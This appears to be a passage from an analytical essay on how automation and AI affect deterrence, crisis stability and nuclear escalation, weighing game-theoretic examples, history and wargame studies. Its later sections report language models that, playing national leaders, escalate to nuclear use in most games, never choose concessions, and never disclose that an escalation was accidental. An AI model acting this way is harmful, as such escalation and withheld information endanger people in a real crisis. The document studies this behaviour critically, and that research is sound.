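Automation probably makes a threat seem more credible to the public, but the evidence for politicians is mixed. The story tells respondents that the system is definitely on, whereas a real state would have to convince others of this, which is the hardest part of making such a threat. The story also covers only one crisis, in which an aggressor threatens other states to keep them from helping its victim. A state threatening to retaliate for an attack on its own territory starts with a more believable threat, so it may have less to gain from automation.

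In both public samples, people thought a mistaken launch was more likely under automation, by more than 13 points in the first sample. The MPs did not think it was more likely. A rival's fear of an accident may help a state that wants to frighten it, but the state also faces the risk of that accident.

### Fewer attacks, more accidents

Even an automated threat that works can be a bad bargain. Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of attack each year, and automated retaliation would cut this to 0.5%. Suppose the system also has a 0.6% chance each year of firing by mistake and starting a war. The yearly risk of war then rises from 1% to about 1.1%. Over 30 years, if the yearly risks stay the same and are independent of one another, the chances are:

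| | Attack | Firing by mistake | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | 26.0% | – | 26.0% |
| Automated | 14.0% | 16.5% | 28.2% |

The 16.5% is the chance of at least one accident in 30 years if the chance in any one year is 0.6% (1 − 0.994³⁰). A leader who automated retaliation and served for five years would have about a 97% chance of seeing no accident, and might well conclude that the system was safe.

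If a mistaken war is as bad as an attack, automation lowers the total risk only when the yearly chance of a mistake is below half a percent. It would take about 600 years of operation without an error to be 95 percent confident that the chance is that low. Engineers can simulate attacks instead, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is hardly any real data on nuclear war from which to build the simulations.

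The example leaves out human error, and reducing it is the strongest argument for a system like Perimeter. Suppose leaders without such a system have a 0.3% chance each year of launching on a false alarm, and the extra time it gives them cuts this to 0.1%. Automation then slightly lowers the total risk, from about 1.3% to 1.2%. Switching the system on only in a crisis also reduces the time in which it can fail, though Blair thinks an accidental launch is more likely in a crisis.

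For conventional weapons, the sum can favor automation. If the border drones hit a barracks by mistake, the two governments might still stop the fighting. If such an accident is half as bad as an invasion, the automated total in the original example is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is better than 1. A state might therefore reject automated nuclear retaliation and still be tempted to automate its drones, although a border clash between nuclear powers might escalate.

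### Machines in place of soldiers

Automating the decision to retaliate makes a threat more credible because the leader can't back down. But replacing soldiers with machines while leaders keep the decision can make a threat less credible, because a leader who is only bluffing would hesitate to send a brigade like the one in West Berlin but might well send drones.

Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a government would fight. A determined government always sends forces, whether soldiers or drones. A bluffing one sends them 20 percent of the time if they are soldiers and 90 percent of the time if they are drones. Seeing soldiers should therefore raise the rival's estimate that the government will fight from 50 to 83 percent, while seeing drones should raise it only to 53 percent.

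The rival may also attack the machines to test whether the government will retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He had also said that a person on board would have made a big difference. This case is consistent with the argument, though one case proves little.

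Advocates of cheap, expendable forces reply that a government that loses little by retaliating has less need to prove its resolve. This is right for small responses, but retaliation that is easier to carry out may also do less damage. If drones raise the chance of retaliation from 0.5 to 0.9 but halve the damage from 60 to 30, the expected harm to the border town's attacker falls from 30 to 27, and the attack becomes slightly more attractive. A rival might also expect the government to stop once the drones ran out. Using cheap forces shows that a government is willing to start fighting, but it is much weaker evidence that the government would continue once its own people were dying.

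### Why a person usually still decides

The Soviet Union had the sensors, the rockets and a design for connecting them. According to Surikov, his institute's director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry both approved the design before a marshal stopped it. Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, gave the reason in an interview published by the National Security Archive. He said automation was "very dangerous" because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.

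Danilevich also thought automation had become unnecessary, because mobile missiles and submarines could survive an attack and Soviet planners thought a tenth of the arsenal was enough to do unacceptable damage. The United States relied on people to ensure retaliation. From 1961 to 1990 it kept aircraft in the air whose crews could order a launch if ground command centres were destroyed. Unlike the Soviet Union with Perimeter, it told its rival about this system. Blair writes that American commanders also had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions. Officers can make mistakes or disobey, but they can also notice when something doesn't make sense.

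Leaders also dislike giving up control. Soviet officials announced that they would answer even one American nuclear weapon with their entire arsenal. Danilevich said this was propaganda, and that "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". An automatic system would have prevented that discussion. It would also have given an enemy hacker a way to start a war or block retaliation.

Several nuclear powers have since pledged to keep people in control, though Russia has not. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions. That claim is too confident, because a frightened government with few missiles and little warning time would have stronger reasons to automate than the Soviet Union had. Some American scholars have also called for the United States to build its own Dead Hand.

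The person left in an automated system may also have less real choice than it appears. The officer in the Perimeter bunker would have had a checklist, dead phone lines and strong signs that his country had just been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done there, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

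## Speed, surprise and the pressure to strike first

A government can start a war it doesn't want because it believes the other side is about to start one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing. Two states in a crisis are in the same position if striking first gives a large advantage.

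### When striking first pays

Suppose that a state loses nothing if peace holds, 20 if it strikes first, and 60 if its rival strikes first. Striking first loses it 20 whatever the rival was planning, while waiting has an expected loss of 60q, where q is the chance that the rival attacks. Striking first therefore gives the smaller expected loss when q is above 20/60, or one-third. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk".

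| | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Strike if an attack is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 60 | 1/3 |
| AI favours surprise | 10 | 100 | 1/10 |
| Well-protected forces | 45 | 50 | 9/10 |

In the second row, AI weapons destroy more of the enemy's forces in a first strike, so the attacker suffers less retaliation and the victim loses more. A state that puts the chance that its rival will attack at 15 percent would wait at the starting point but strike in the second row, although neither side has become more hostile. In the third row, both sides' weapons can survive an attack, so striking first gains almost nothing, a condition strategists call crisis stability.

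Schelling found that mutual fear does not gradually turn a small suspicion into a large one when both leaders are calculating and know the basic risks. Suppose each knows there is a 15 percent chance that the other will attack through madness or error. If each would strike first only when the chance of being attacked exceeded one-third, neither has a reason to strike, both know it, and the risk on each side stays at 15 percent. If even one side's threshold drops to one-tenth, that side will strike, the other will expect it and try to strike sooner, and war is certain. Schelling got a gradual spiral only when he assumed that frightened people become more likely to shoot, which frightens the other person further. Real leaders probably act on some mixture of calculation and fear.

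Leaders seem to have usually had a high threshold for striking first. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, cite the political scientist Dan Reiter's argument that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. They add that military accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. A leader who strikes first to avoid a possible war makes war certain, and may lose allies. The fear is that AI could make waiting look much more dangerous than it has in the past.

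### Less time to decide

Armies want AI partly because it is fast. A force that finds targets and coordinates its attacks sooner than its opponent can keep the opponent reacting to events that are already over. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) warns that leaders may then fear losing a conventional war before they have had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by preparing to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or by giving junior commanders authority to fire. Both precautions make an accidental nuclear war more likely. People also tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgments when short of time.

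Horowitz, who oversaw policy on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also presents the case against this fear. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional wars that quickly go badly wrong, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine their deterrent. Software can give leaders time as well as take it away. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten minutes to confirm the launch. If software can confirm it in two, the leader has 28 minutes to think instead of 20.

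The extra eight minutes help only if the warning is right. Like an automated retaliation system, the warning software would have to learn mostly from simulations, and an enemy might find a way to fool it. A government that trusted the system completely might also remove the watch officers, leaving nobody to doubt a false alarm as Petrov did in 1983. Horowitz thinks armed forces have strong reasons to avoid this, because they test their systems, dislike giving up control and want weapons that work. It is probably safest to use the time the software saves for human checking, but a government under pressure could just as easily use it to launch sooner.

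### The flash war

On May 6, 2010, the main American share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). One very large order to sell stock-index futures had set off further selling by high-speed trading programs. Much of the damage came from how these programs reacted to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that the programs then bought and resold the same contracts to one another in rapid succession.

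Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes swarms on both sides responding to each other too quickly for anyone to step in. Such a war might begin on a border when a defending state's drone misidentifies a neighbour's patrol drone as an attacker and destroys it. The neighbour's software is programmed to hit the launch site of anything that fires on its drones. The defender's software classifies that strike as the start of an invasion and releases the rest of the swarm. Each army approved its own rules, but neither could test them against the other's because both kept them secret.

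Scharre adds that soldiers can follow vague instructions, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, points out that today's chatbots, unlike older automation, can reason about context and stakes. This weakens arguments that assume software is rigid. But a system that usually understands its instructions may still misread an unfamiliar enemy in a crisis, and armies have few real crises to test it on.

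Stock exchanges have since adopted circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share if its price moves too fast. Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar. No authority can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armed forces build circuit breakers into their own systems. A state could, for example, program its drones to stop after a first exchange of fire and wait for an operator. This would be dangerous during an invasion, when the enemy would keep firing, but it might be well worth the risk on a quiet border, where most alarms are false.

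The comparison with the stock market also has limits. Trading programs act in thousandths of a second, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres and carries only one explosive charge. Commanders could not approve each attack in a large drone battle, but they might have time to call off the next wave. Missile defence and cyberattack are more like trading because they happen much faster. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews trusted the system's identification of targets too much. Those mistakes killed people but did not widen the war.

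A flash war between drones could push leaders towards nuclear war, though it would not become one on its own as long as people control the nuclear weapons. Leaders might learn of the battle only when it was half lost, with no clear account of who began it, and sharply raise their estimate of q.

### Finding missiles and submarines

A nuclear power has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first attack. Several countries protect theirs by moving missiles around on large trucks or in submarines. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Johnson argues that AI could make hunting for these weapons faster, cheaper and more effective. Drones could watch the roads the trucks use while software combines the drones' pictures with satellite images and intercepted signals. At sea, a state could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters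 between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and train software to recognise passing submarines.

An example from Schelling shows why better tracking would matter. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate and has 400. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, the enemy has to fire two at each, or 800 in all, to leave only 100. If better tracking raises the chance to 75 percent, the enemy needs only 400.

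But the trucks are hard to hit even after an enemy has found them. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck can travel nearly seven kilometres in the ten minutes that a missile might take to arrive, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. The attacker would have to follow every truck continuously and pass each new position to the weapons while the other side tried to hide them. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each truck, independently of the others, it would destroy all of a group of 50 only about 8 percent of the time. It would destroy all of a group of ten about 60 percent of the time, so a country with a small arsenal has much more to fear.

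Submarines are even harder to track in real time, because underwater drones have little room for batteries and signals travel poorly through seawater. Horowitz writes that even in the narrow passages British and Chinese submarines have to use, an enemy would need so many sensors that better AI would not be enough without advances in batteries and smaller electronics.

He acknowledges that the danger would grow if AI and these other technologies improved faster than most experts expect. Such forecasts have a poor record. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research. OpenAI and Anthropic published AI proofs of major open problems within ten years. Faster research might also improve batteries, but ships would still have to lay the sensors, and submarine crews would look for ways to evade them.

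*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a broader reply from James Fearon, the political scientist whose work on credible threats Sacks drew on. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such tracking, even if the AI behind it were far more intelligent than people. But Rendall and his co-authors point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. A government that wrongly believes an enemy can find its submarines will put the loss from waiting at 100, and the enemy can't easily disprove that belief without revealing how its sensors work.

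Ukraine's drone attack on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025 partly tested whether an attack on a state's nuclear forces would provoke a nuclear strike. Russia did not respond with one. This is only partly reassuring, because parked bombers are among the easiest nuclear forces to hit, and the attack left Russia's missiles and submarines able to retaliate.

### Command systems with two jobs

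An attack can also threaten a nuclear arsenal without being aimed at it. Suppose the defender in a border war jams a satellite to cut off the neighbour's drones, and the same satellite carries the neighbour's nuclear launch orders. The neighbour's leaders lose their link to the missiles and can't tell whether this is a side effect or the start of a nuclear attack. They may raise their estimate of q from 5 percent to 40 percent, which is above even the one-third threshold. The danger therefore arises even though the AI has not changed the consequences of striking first or of waiting. Specialists call this inadvertent escalation, because the defender jammed the satellite deliberately but did not mean the jamming to be so threatening.

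Horowitz accepts that command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces complicate his argument that nuclear powers can cope with a rapid conventional defeat. Johnson is more worried about hackers, who could use AI to find weaknesses in such systems faster and might break in without the owner knowing. Armies that depend on networked drones and AI targeting software also give their enemies a stronger reason to attack the network, and software that ranks targets by military value may not identify which ones serve nuclear forces too.

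The obvious remedy is to give nuclear forces their own satellites and cables and tell rivals which ones they are. This is expensive, and it shows an enemy that wants to disarm the other side exactly what to hit. A cheaper measure is for a state to list the shared systems it knows about and bar its targeting software from recommending them as targets. The list will be incomplete, but it would prevent some mistakes.

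### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz thinks both the pessimists and the optimists could be right at different times. People often expect too much of a new technology, so its perceived effectiveness runs ahead of its actual effectiveness. After some failures, they may trust it less than it deserves even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. He calls these stages the automation bias period, the trust gap period and the calibrated period. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment would be better.)

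He sees the greatest danger in the first stage. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to report, and followed its mistaken advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

Such a mistake could be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000, and an AI warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks. Its operators believe it gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000, but the true rate is one in 100. When the alarm sounds, the operators will think there is a 91 percent chance that the attack is real, when the correct figure is 9 percent. If their leaders are willing to strike once that chance exceeds one-third, they will strike when they should wait.

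Too little trust also causes problems. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to the better repeating rifles already available. In a more recent survey, soldiers who might have to call for air support preferred aircraft with pilots to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. If commanders distrusted a good AI warning system in the same way, they might ignore it when it correctly identified a radar alarm as false.

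Horowitz doesn't claim that every technology goes through these stages, and there is reason to doubt that nuclear warning would reach the last one. Operators need experience to calibrate their trust, and a warning system might run for decades without encountering a real attack. They can count false alarms, but they can't learn how the system would perform against an enemy determined to deceive it. Each major update would also make some of their experience out of date. Training helps, and so would trusting the system slightly less than its record seems to justify. Horowitz says that such a gap in trust, if small, could be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

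In his view, a state's willingness to adopt risky automation depends mainly on how confident it is in its second strike. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a fast but unreliable system, while one that fears losing its arsenal in the first hour may accept the risk of an accident. Horowitz and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019. The 2026 article names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as states that might be tempted to automate, and suggests that American officials' lack of enthusiasm for automation may reflect confidence in their second strike.

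This is plausible but largely untested, as Horowitz says. Russia is an awkward case because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed nuclear bombers without crews. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which is a different reason from doubting its second strike. He also notes that such craft could make retaliation more certain because they could stay at sea or in the air for months, although nobody would be on board to deal with a fault. Other influences may matter as much. For example, dictators who distrust their officers may prefer machines that can't disobey.

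If Horowitz is right, however, a state that hunts its rival's submarines may endanger itself. The rival becomes less sure that it could launch a second strike, automates more of its warning and launch systems to compensate, and is then more likely to fire by mistake.

### Which weapons to limit

AI weapons rank differently by how much they encourage a first strike than by how repellent they are. A network of unarmed sensors that could track every missile submarine might do more to start a nuclear war than any drone that hunts infantry. The border drones could encourage a first strike in a conventional war if a surprise attack with them would cripple the neighbour's army, but that varies by border. Automated guns that protect a missile base from drones reduce the reward for attacking first, because they make the base's weapons more likely to survive. A shield that could stop every missile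 aimed at a whole country would increase that reward, because the rival could not retaliate.

On similar grounds, Ellsberg criticised an American proposal to place medium-range missiles at unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have added little to American retaliation, because a Soviet first strike could have destroyed them. But they would have made an American first strike much more damaging, and so given Soviet leaders more reason to attack if they feared one. A fleet of autonomous submarine hunters would have much the same defect, since it would be most useful to a state that meant to strike first.

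This is a stronger case for limits than the general one against AI weapons, and part of it holds even if the rival doesn't reciprocate. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. Starting from the AI row of the table, suppose a state visibly gives up its submarine hunters, and this reduces the rival's loss from being struck from 100 to 60. The rival's threshold then rises from one-tenth to one-sixth. If the state didn't intend to strike first, it is now safer because its rival's weapons are less vulnerable.

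Some strategists would reject this trade-off. Herman Kahn, a colleague of Ellsberg's, argued that a state able to launch an effective first strike can deter provocations short of nuclear war, because its enemy will be afraid of pushing it too far. Destroying some of the enemy's missiles could also save many lives if a nuclear war had already begun. Ellsberg rejected Kahn's policy. Its main drawback, as the calculation shows, is that an enemy with more to fear from a first strike has more reason to strike first itself.

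States would also find it hard to give up submarine tracking altogether. Navies use the same sensors to protect their ships from ordinary submarines, and they need to know whether their own missile submarines are safe. Schelling thought the United States had to search hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that none existed. A workable limit would therefore probably allow research but restrict large deployments of sensors and hunting drones in waters where missile submarines patrol. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a broader promise that a state's AI development will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

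The states that most need limits on automated launch would be the hardest to bring into an agreement. Horowitz suggests that nuclear powers promise to keep people in control of launch decisions, but he expects those with insecure arsenals to be the least willing to sign. A rival that wants them to sign may first have to stop threatening their missiles.

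## What wargames and experiments have found

Governments have little experience with crises in which both sides rely on AI, so researchers use wargames to test their ideas about speed and credibility. In a wargame, players make decisions in an invented conflict, and a set of rules or an umpire determines the consequences. In some games people command machines, in others they face a rival that has AI, and in many recent ones AI models play the leaders. A result from one kind of game is weak evidence about the others.

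### People commanding machines

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an early wargame with autonomous forces. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) report in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that the speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation, as people who fear a flash war would expect. The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, much as a government might put its missiles on alert.

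The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits the argument that a rival learns more about a government's resolve from soldiers than from drones. However, replacing crewed forces with machines did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. RAND calls the report exploratory. One game can show that machine speed can cause unintended escalation, but not how often it would.

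The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that machines can also calm a crisis. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he put groups of national security professionals through similar crises in which an enemy shot down one of their aircraft. Groups that lost a drone retaliated less than groups that lost a crewed aircraft. Because it compares groups, the study is stronger evidence than a single game. Its result also matches President Trump's decision in 2019 not to strike Iran for shooting down a US drone.

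The two results are compatible because Lin-Greenberg's players had time to decide how to respond to losing a machine, while the danger in RAND's game came from machines that acted before people could decide. A government may be willing to overlook a lost drone, but it can't make that choice if its software has already destroyed the launcher that fired the missile.

Drones could also make war more likely even if each incident is less dangerous, because leaders may send them where they would not risk a crew. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 20 percent chance of starting a war, and the loss of a drone has a 5 percent chance. A state that loses one crewed aircraft in a year has a 20 percent risk of war, but if it loses ten drones instead, the risk is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5 percent figure also assumes that people respond with restraint, so it might be too low if software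 chose the response. A state that wants drone losses to be less likely to lead to war should therefore have a person choose the response, even if its drones fly themselves.

### People facing rivals with AI

In the CSIS games of 2023, players who had an estimate of their rival's AI capability did not differ significantly in their first responses from players who had none. The 29 players led a country whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The designers had fixed the rival's moves, so the rival escalated whatever the players did. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. No player in either group relied on military measures alone.

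If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 15 players. With groups that small, a statistical test could reliably detect a difference only if it were very large, such as half of one group choosing a response and almost everyone in the other choosing it. CSIS nevertheless concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but the experiment is too small to support that claim. The players were also only told about the rival's AI. No machine acted faster than they could, so the game did not test the danger seen in RAND's game.

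The players' discussions are still useful. The players wanted more surveillance of the rival but realised that its warning software might mistake this for preparation for an attack. In later rounds, the rival bombed the ally's bases and then hit the players' early-warning radars and satellites with conventional weapons. CSIS concludes that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely once the two sides are fighting. It also warns that attacking a rival's networks could blind the rival and trigger an automated system like Perimeter.

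A rival's weapons can also change what voters will accept. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz described two survey experiments with Americans. Support for developing autonomous weapons was significantly higher when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and when the weapons would protect American troops. Earlier polls had found wide opposition, but respondents were asked about the weapons in isolation.

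Like the British experiments on automated nuclear threats, these surveys measure what people say about an imagined situation. They also predate the war in Ukraine, so the effect may be larger or smaller today. But they suggest a government that holds back alone could lose public support for its restraint as its rivals build AI weapons. It would face less public pressure to build them if its rivals held back too.

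### The first games between AI models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models, the software behind chatbots, play national leaders. In each game, copies of one model led eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

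In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Unlike most later studies, this one included a human comparison, but it offered no nuclear options.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They used a small model with little safety training and ran each version of the game ten times. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76. When they instead made its answers less random, the score fell to 3.33. The simulated countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, but less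 so.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their score is a poor basis for that conclusion because it counts only escalation, so a country that gave in to all its enemy's demands would have scored very well. Their instruction was also fewer than 50 words long. If an instruction that short can make a model escalate less, a careless or aggressive one could presumably make it escalate more.

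### Payne's nuclear crises

The most widely reported experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns in total. A turn works as follows:

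1. Each model assesses the situation, including how honest its opponent has been.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces what it intends to do and then chooses what it will actually do. The two can differ.
4. Both actions take effect together, and territory shifts towards the side that escalated further.
5. A nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that makes it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knows it was one.

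The menu has 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. A side wins if it gains enough territory, or if it is ahead when time runs out.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets. This figure may slightly overstate actual use, because two of the steps above Payne's threshold are threats against cities, not strikes. In 76 percent of the games, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would destroy cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two, accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

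Nuclear moves, including alerts and threats, seldom made the opponent back down. Payne counted 268 of them, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 percent. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives 25 percent as the rate after tactical nuclear use. But the full paper puts the rate after tactical use at 18 percent, and one of its tables shows de-escalation in only 4 of 28 cases, or 14 percent. All these rates are low, though two or three different responses would noticeably change a rate based on 28 cases.

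Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The models did sometimes become less violent, but the mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the games. The models could have told their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none did, and they tended to treat an opponent's accidents as deliberate. An AI adviser that behaved the same way would be dangerous in a real crisis, where leaders may need to explain an accident quickly.

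### The effect of deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, but half of them ended well before it because one side had gained enough territory to win. If a game reached its deadline, the side with more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of six games, counting its game against itself once for each side. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games against other models and crossed the threshold in every game it played.

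The formula for an attacker's decision helps to explain this. With the starting values for the border town, an attack is worth 60 − 20 − 30, or +10. A real government would still face retaliation the next day, but on the last turn of a game the opponent has no chance to retaliate. The 30 for retaliation therefore drops out, and the attack is worth +40. GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It noted that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

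Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. Some of the games with deadlines involved an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government, while the games without them were about alliances and shifts in power. A cleaner test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

GPT-5.2 lost when its opponents learned that it would not match their escalation and took its territory. These defeats are weak evidence against one-sided restraint, because the rules award territory to the side that escalates further, so restraint was bound to lose unless the opponent also held back. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

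### How much the rules explain

The same scoring makes the absence of concessions less surprising, because a model that conceded would normally lose territory, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. One included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and a model that attacks after reading this may simply be following the text. However, Claude opened one game in that scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, because it considered the intelligence too uncertain to act on.

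A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the game's accident rule, under which accidents can only make an action more severe. Such accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. The post is right that those two wars are poor evidence of what GPT-5.2 was willing to do. But the rule does not explain the frequent use of tactical nuclear weapons, since the models chose most of it.

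The closest study to a replication had a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

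League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals matter more than the character of the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could invent moves, while Payne's had to choose from a menu. They say they do not know which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the models' training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter their rivals. Much less has been published about how to accept a defeat. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model might draw on those books mainly when it is instructed to win.

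Panda and Reddie also object to treating such games as evidence about people. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, and that a game between language models produces data only about language models. Payne partly agrees, and says researchers must first check where the models do and don't reason like people.

Leo Keay is more optimistic about learning from the models. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, he describes hundreds of simulated runs of specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to come when one side was about to lose the conventional war. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay says exercises with human players produced similar results. But he gave the model military doctrine and lessons from earlier wargames, which may explain some of the similarity.

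### One model, very different results

Two later studies included GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared across different tests. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for the last move in a game against a country without nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the leaders expected to win and that a nuclear launch would bring victory without retaliation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend responses to written crises. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

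| Test | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country for up to 12–20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make one final move, with no retaliation possible | 100% of runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's figures again include some threats against cities. They also count whole games rather than single decisions, which makes nuclear use look more common. His games had about 31 decisions each. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its decisions, and each decision was independent, 47 percent of such games would involve nuclear use. At 9 percent, the figure would be 95 percent. This is only a rough guide, because decisions within a game affect one another. But a model can avoid nuclear weapons in most decisions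 and still use them in nearly every long crisis.

In Touchent's test, the victim can't strike back, so there is no deterrence. The test measures whether anything besides the chance of winning restrains a model. Very little restrained most of the models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the 30 Japanese runs. With an English prompt, it launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning mentioned moral costs more often, although the prompt did not mention them.

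The benchmark is much larger, with about 380,000 answers, and uses real countries. The models recommended threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of their answers to the escalation questions, far more often than they recommended using it. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

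They also asked each model every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent or more cautious. AI companies have since released new models, which might behave differently.

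### Advisers, not commanders

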